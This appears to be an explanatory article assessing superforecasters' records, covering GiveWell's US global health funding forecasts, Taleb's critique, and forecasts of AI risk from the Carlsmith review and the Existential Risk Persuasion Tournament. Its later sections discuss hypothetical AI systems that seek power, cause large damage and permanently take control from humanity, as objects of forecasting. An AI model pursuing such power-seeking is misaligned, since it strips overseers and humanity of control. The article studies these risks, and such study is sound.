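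GiveWell summarised the superforecasters' view as a cut of about 50% in US global health spending by the 2026 fiscal year, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The median forecasts were that funding would be 65% of its 2024 level and that the government would spend 80% of what was available, and GiveWell multiplied the two to get 52%. This method is rough because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the product. Someone who expected deep cuts in funding may also have expected officials to hold back more of what was left.

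Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025) sets out a narrower test for the six questions. Three of them depend on figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, which mainly counts the money Congress provides, whether or not officials spend it. The table compares the forecasts with the amounts in KFF's *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area* (2026). All percentages are shares of 2024 funding.

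| Funding | 2024 level | Median forecast | 80% range | 2026 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health, total | $12.37 billion | 65% | 22–91% | $11.3 billion (91%) |
| HIV | $5.44 billion | 67% | 15–97% | $5.2 billion (96%) |
| Malaria | $1.06 billion | 56% | 11–90% | about $1 billion (about 95%) |

Under these rules, the superforecasters were much too pessimistic. Their median implied a 35% fall in total funding, but it fell by about 9%, at the very top of their 80% range. Malaria funding was above the forecast range. The three misses are related, because one spending law largely decided all three results and HIV funding makes up nearly half of the total.

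The forecast looks better when judged by its probabilities than by its median. The superforecasters divided the possible totals into five bands and gave the highest chance, 40%, to the band from 70% to 100%, where the result fell. The squared errors across the five bands add up to a score of 0.52, where lower is better. Someone with no opinion, who gave each band 20%, would have scored 0.80. So the forecast had some value, but the median alone would have misled a client.

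The superforecasters had also noted the reason they turned out to be wrong, which was that Congress often provides more aid than a president requests and had done so throughout Trump's first term. Congress did so again in 2026, when the international affairs budget, which covers diplomacy and aid, was 66% above the administration's request, according to the advocacy group USGLC's *FY26 International Affairs Budget Analysis* (2026). The superforecasters had the right base rate but moved too far from it in response to the dramatic news of that March, which is nearly the reverse of what they did after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

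GiveWell cared more about spending than about what Congress approved, and the result on spending is less clear. *A Huge Grab of Power* (Barry-Jester, 2026) found that officials had made little or no effort to spend $524 million for family planning, $165 million for nutrition and $109 million for neglected tropical diseases. *Congress allocated $1.3 billion that the Trump administration hasn't spent* (Tanis, 2026) reported more than $1 billion of unspent aid as the fiscal year ended. Some unspent money can carry over, however, because Congress made most of the health funding available for two years and the main HIV programme's funding available for five (KFF, 2026).

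The best partial figures suggest that a halving was too pessimistic as well. *U.S. Foreign Assistance* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) reports that by the end of March 2026, US spending on foreign assistance was at 72% of its level at the same point in 2024, and new commitments were at 74%. These figures cover only half a year and include all kinds of development and humanitarian aid, so they cannot establish whether a halving was too pessimistic for health.

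GiveWell had also asked others for spending forecasts. Nine outside experts averaged 52%, the same as the superforecasters, and GiveWell's own staff said 36%. Four forecasters on Metaculus said 71%, and an experiment using the AI model Claude gave 68%. If health spending turns out near 72%, the cheapest methods will have been more accurate than the $144,000 one. That would be weak evidence, though, because only four people forecast on Metaculus and the comparison covers a single question.

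A fourth question has an ambiguous baseline, which forecasting skill can't fix. It asked how total foreign aid commitments in 2026 would compare with 2024, using a US government database. When the question opened, the database showed $38.7 billion for 2024, but agencies had not finished reporting. The figure later rose to $82.3 billion, according to Devex, a news site covering international development. The rules give the old figure without specifying whether later revisions count. The superforecasters' median of 66% could therefore mean about $25 billion or about $54 billion. If commitments in 2026 came to $30 billion, the answer would be 77% using the old figure and 36% using the new one. Some superforecasters saw the problem, and one used $65 billion as a starting point instead.

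The last two questions are about funding for the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and for the vaccine alliance Gavi. Both remain open because they cover contributions up to 2028 and 2030. They may be a better test of superforecasters against experts, because the two groups disagreed. The superforecasters expected the Global Fund to raise 83% of its $18 billion target, while the forecasts of five outside experts averaged 59%.

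GiveWell wrote that "we don't put substantial weight on any specific numerical estimate" and concluded mainly that large cuts were plausible, which it could probably have learned from the news. The wide ranges were arguably the more useful part of the purchase, since they gave GiveWell a reason not to plan around a single figure.

### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb, the former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, has a more basic complaint. He argues that accuracy on yes-or-no questions is a poor measure of how well someone is protected against rare, extreme losses. Suppose a town faces two dangers, each with a 5% chance of happening this year: a burst pipe that would cost $1 million and a dam failure that would cost $1 billion. The expected losses are $50,000 and $50 million. If a forecaster gives each a 2% chance, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.03², or 0.0009, in both cases. The two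 mistakes count equally in the score, but the forecaster has underestimated the expected loss from the pipe by $30,000 and from the dam by $30 million.

The answer to a threshold question also doesn't show how large the event was. The COVID-19 question would have had the same answer, and each forecaster's score would have been the same, whether the world had 250,000 cases or 25 million. Taleb thinks this matters most for events such as wars, pandemics and financial crashes, where a few extreme ones cause most of the damage.

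Tetlock accepts much of this. He and Taleb set out the distinction in a 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*. After Taleb renewed the attack, Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that forecasting tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts give better probabilities, not to measure extreme risks. That aim required questions with quick answers. They see the two approaches as complementary. Taleb wants to avoid missing a catastrophe, even if that means many false alarms, while tournaments reward people for avoiding both kinds of error.

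They also argue that a government cannot prepare for every possible disaster, so it has to decide which precautions are worth the money, and that decision depends on some judgement of probability even if nobody states it. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner add that much of the damage from a shock such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 comes from what follows. Forecasters might not have foreseen the attacks, but they could have given useful odds afterwards on whether the United States would go to war in Afghanistan.

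These replies show why probabilities are useful, but not that superforecasters are good at estimating very small ones. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that it is unclear how much their methods improve estimates of rare, high-impact events. Scoring forecasts can't settle this quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance, and none happens. Even if the true chance of each had been ten times higher, at 1%, there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing none.

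## What its superforecasters have said about AI

### The review of Carlsmith's report

In Good Judgment's best-known AI project, which ran from August 2022 to spring 2023, superforecasters reviewed a report by Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, on whether advanced AI systems might seek power and permanently take control from humanity. They gave their own probabilities for each step of the report's argument, though nobody can score these forecasts yet. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project. Open Philanthropy took over after FTX collapsed, paying for an outside review of its own employee's report under the $231,000 contract mentioned earlier.

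At first, 21 superforecasters, 10 of whom had expertise in AI, worked alone. The company then moved the questions to a shared platform, where 12 more joined and the forecasters could challenge one another. They made their final updates in May 2023.

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, and that make and carry out plans which take into account what the systems could do with more power. The report breaks the danger into six premises. The table, drawn from Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gives the superforecasters' final medians beside Carlsmith's own figures. Each percentage is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

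| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 80% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 58% | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% |
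| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 5% | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 40% | 95% |

Multiplying each column gives about 0.2% for the superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith. The first four premises give 10% and 14%, so the two sides nearly agree on the chance that power-seeking AI will cause a trillion-dollar disaster. They disagree mainly about whether the disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control. The sixth premise is partly an ethical question, as Carlsmith points out, and forecasting skill helps little with it. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95%, their product would have risen only to 0.5%.

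The superforecasters also directly estimated the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. Their median was 1%, about five times the product of the medians for the individual premises. Multiplying medians can account for part of a gap like this. If three forecasters each give 90% to a different one of three premises and 10% to the other two, each gets an overall probability of 0.9%. But the median for every premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 0.1%.

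People's overall estimates can also differ from the product of the probabilities they give for each step. In the first round, one forecaster with AI expertise gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.4%, but put the overall risk at 15%. The higher figure may be sensible. People find it hard to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened, so they may give the next step too low a probability, and these errors multiply. The survey asked reviewers whether this problem, sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy, had affected their answers. Across the first round, however, the median direct answer was 0.3%, lower than the 0.9% obtained by multiplying the medians for each step, so the 1% is a rough figure.

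The forecasters also disagreed widely. First-round answers ranged from 0.001% to 100% on the fourth premise and from 0% to 70% on the fifth. Those with AI expertise were, if anything, less worried about a trillion-dollar disaster, with a median of 13.5% on the fourth premise against 40% for the others. These groups are small, but the result counts against the idea that superforecasters gave low numbers only because they didn't know the field.

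Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not change it much. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also expected them to give lower numbers than his, which is a sound reason for a small update. Suppose he had thought there was an 80% chance that their estimate would be lower than his 5%, and that he would raise his own to 9% if theirs was higher. To be consistent, he should then drop only to 4% on seeing a lower estimate, because 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%.

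His reaction to the written arguments is a weaker reason. As he acknowledges, much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give considerations both sides already know. Good forecasters may be better at judging this even if they can't explain their judgment well in writing.

The lack of a track record is a harder problem to overcome. Hatch has said the evidence supports forecasts one or two years ahead, but this one extends 47 years. It also concerns something that has never happened, so there is no obvious historical rate to start from.

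There are still good reasons to ask outsiders. One reader of Carlsmith's post valued the exercise as a check on the beliefs of large effective altruist organisations, which try to spend money where it does the most good and often fund work on AI risk. Many people who work on AI risk chose the job because they already thought the danger was serious, so they will tend to express concern when surveyed. Whether an AI system could overcome every government's resistance is also partly a question about politics and war, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

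### AGI and the Samotsvety forecasts

The commission also included questions about AGI, which closely resemble ones that FTX put to other forecasters in 2022. FTX defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. The superforecasters' median probabilities were 12% that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

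The superforecasters were twice as confident, at 80%, that the systems in Carlsmith's first premise would be possible by 2070. The two forecasts are consistent because they use different definitions, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to explain such a large gap.

The superforecasters then assumed that AGI would exist by 2070 and estimated the chance that, by 2200, losing control of it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future. Their median was 6%. This is consistent with their 1% estimate for Carlsmith's scenario, which only covered the period to 2070 and did not assume AGI would exist.

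Samotsvety, the forecasting group that Yagudin helps run, gave a much higher estimate. Many of its members had strong records on Good Judgment Open, and a few were superforecasters. In 2022, 11 members gave a combined estimate of 38% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070. They also gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years.

The risk questions differed. Samotsvety's had no end date and covered any catastrophe caused by AI, including deliberate misuse, while Good Judgment's covered only loss of control. That probably explains some of the difference between 38% and 6%, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

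Samotsvety had also recruited some members through social connections, which gave it closer ties to effective altruism. The five forecasters who had not been heavily involved in that movement before joining gave a combined forecast of 23%, still almost four times the superforecasters' figure. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report, so the two groups had seen much of the same argument. Forecasters with good records on short-range questions can evidently still disagree widely about AI.

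### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and debated them together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a larger study run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Good Judgment Inc is connected to it mainly through the participants. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters had built their records in tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project.

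The table gives median probabilities for events by 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Forecasters who thought extinction unlikely argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. This is a reasonable argument against extinction, but a much weaker one for thinking that people would keep control, which is the issue in Carlsmith's fifth premise.

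The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that those who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. This suggests that they understood the other participants, but it does not show that their AI forecasts were accurate, because members of a group can agree and still be wrong.

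Four months of discussion changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they faced little risk that events would soon embarrass them. The researchers also found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried others were.

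Participants also gave more ordinary explanations. One said their group barely argued, and disputed that most superforecasters had engaged deeply with the arguments. Another often waited more than a week for feedback from teammates, most of whom were identified only by anonymous usernames. These are individual accounts, and some people found the later discussions better. But the accounts weaken the claim that superforecasters heard the best case for AI risk and rejected it, since some may hardly have heard it.

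The expert sample was also skewed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, while a fifth of the superforecasters did, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected the tournament's participants to be less sensitive to the format, which seems likely, but the effect on the public was large enough to justify caution about the difference between 0.4% and 3%.

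The superforecasters' longer-range answers were not always consistent. In a survey after the tournament, their median chance of world economic output growing by more than 15% in a year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. In the same survey, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, using almost the same definition as FTX. A few months later, Good Judgment's panel gave it 40%. The gap could have arisen because the panels contained different people, the survey offered no reward for accuracy, or ChatGPT came out while the survey was under way.

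The Forecasting Research Institute followed up in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, according to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, estimated existential risk at 0.12%. The institute recruited the two groups because they strongly disagreed, so this figure can't represent superforecasters in general, although people sometimes cite it as what superforecasters believe after hearing the arguments.

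### What has happened since

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, including four on AI abilities. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
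| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off in all four cases. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by nearly four to one. The other three results add less evidence than they seem to, because a single mistake about the general speed of AI progress would affect all four.

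The superforecasters' caution about new technology helped them more on climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The experts were also further off on the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend, though combining their forecasts helped.

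*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a separate experiment with similar results, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from Hypermind, a different forecasting company, underestimated progress by more than any other group. Machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Good Judgment's panel might have done better, but the tournament results give little reason to assume so.

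These misses on the speed of AI progress mostly bear on Carlsmith's first premise, where Good Judgment's panel was already more confident than Carlsmith. The panel's low overall risk estimate came mainly from doubting that an AI disaster would end in permanent loss of control, which test scores can't settle.

The tournament's superforecasters gave low estimates partly because they expected AGI to be far away. In the later survey, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. Faster progress is therefore a reason to move towards 1%, which is still below the experts' 3%.

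The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term dangers, so the results do not show whose risk estimates to trust. This is a problem for superforecasters, whose views get attention because of their accuracy, but it does not support the more worried experts either.

### Newer forecasts and the next tests

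Superforecasters no longer always expect slower AI progress than experts do. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and others. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

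One superforecaster in the survey warned that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI. But the best systems had statistically tied with the human score by July, so even the superforecasters' estimate of 2028 may be too late.

Forecasting questions with near deadlines is the quickest way to build a record on AI. In *What will be the level of accuracy achieved*, Good Judgment Open asked how well the winner of the 2025 ARC Prize would score on puzzles that people can solve but that had been difficult for AI systems. Forecasts on that site come from the public rather than the professional panel.

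The persuasion tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If Bostrom has said so, the result will favour the experts nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly, since they gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%.
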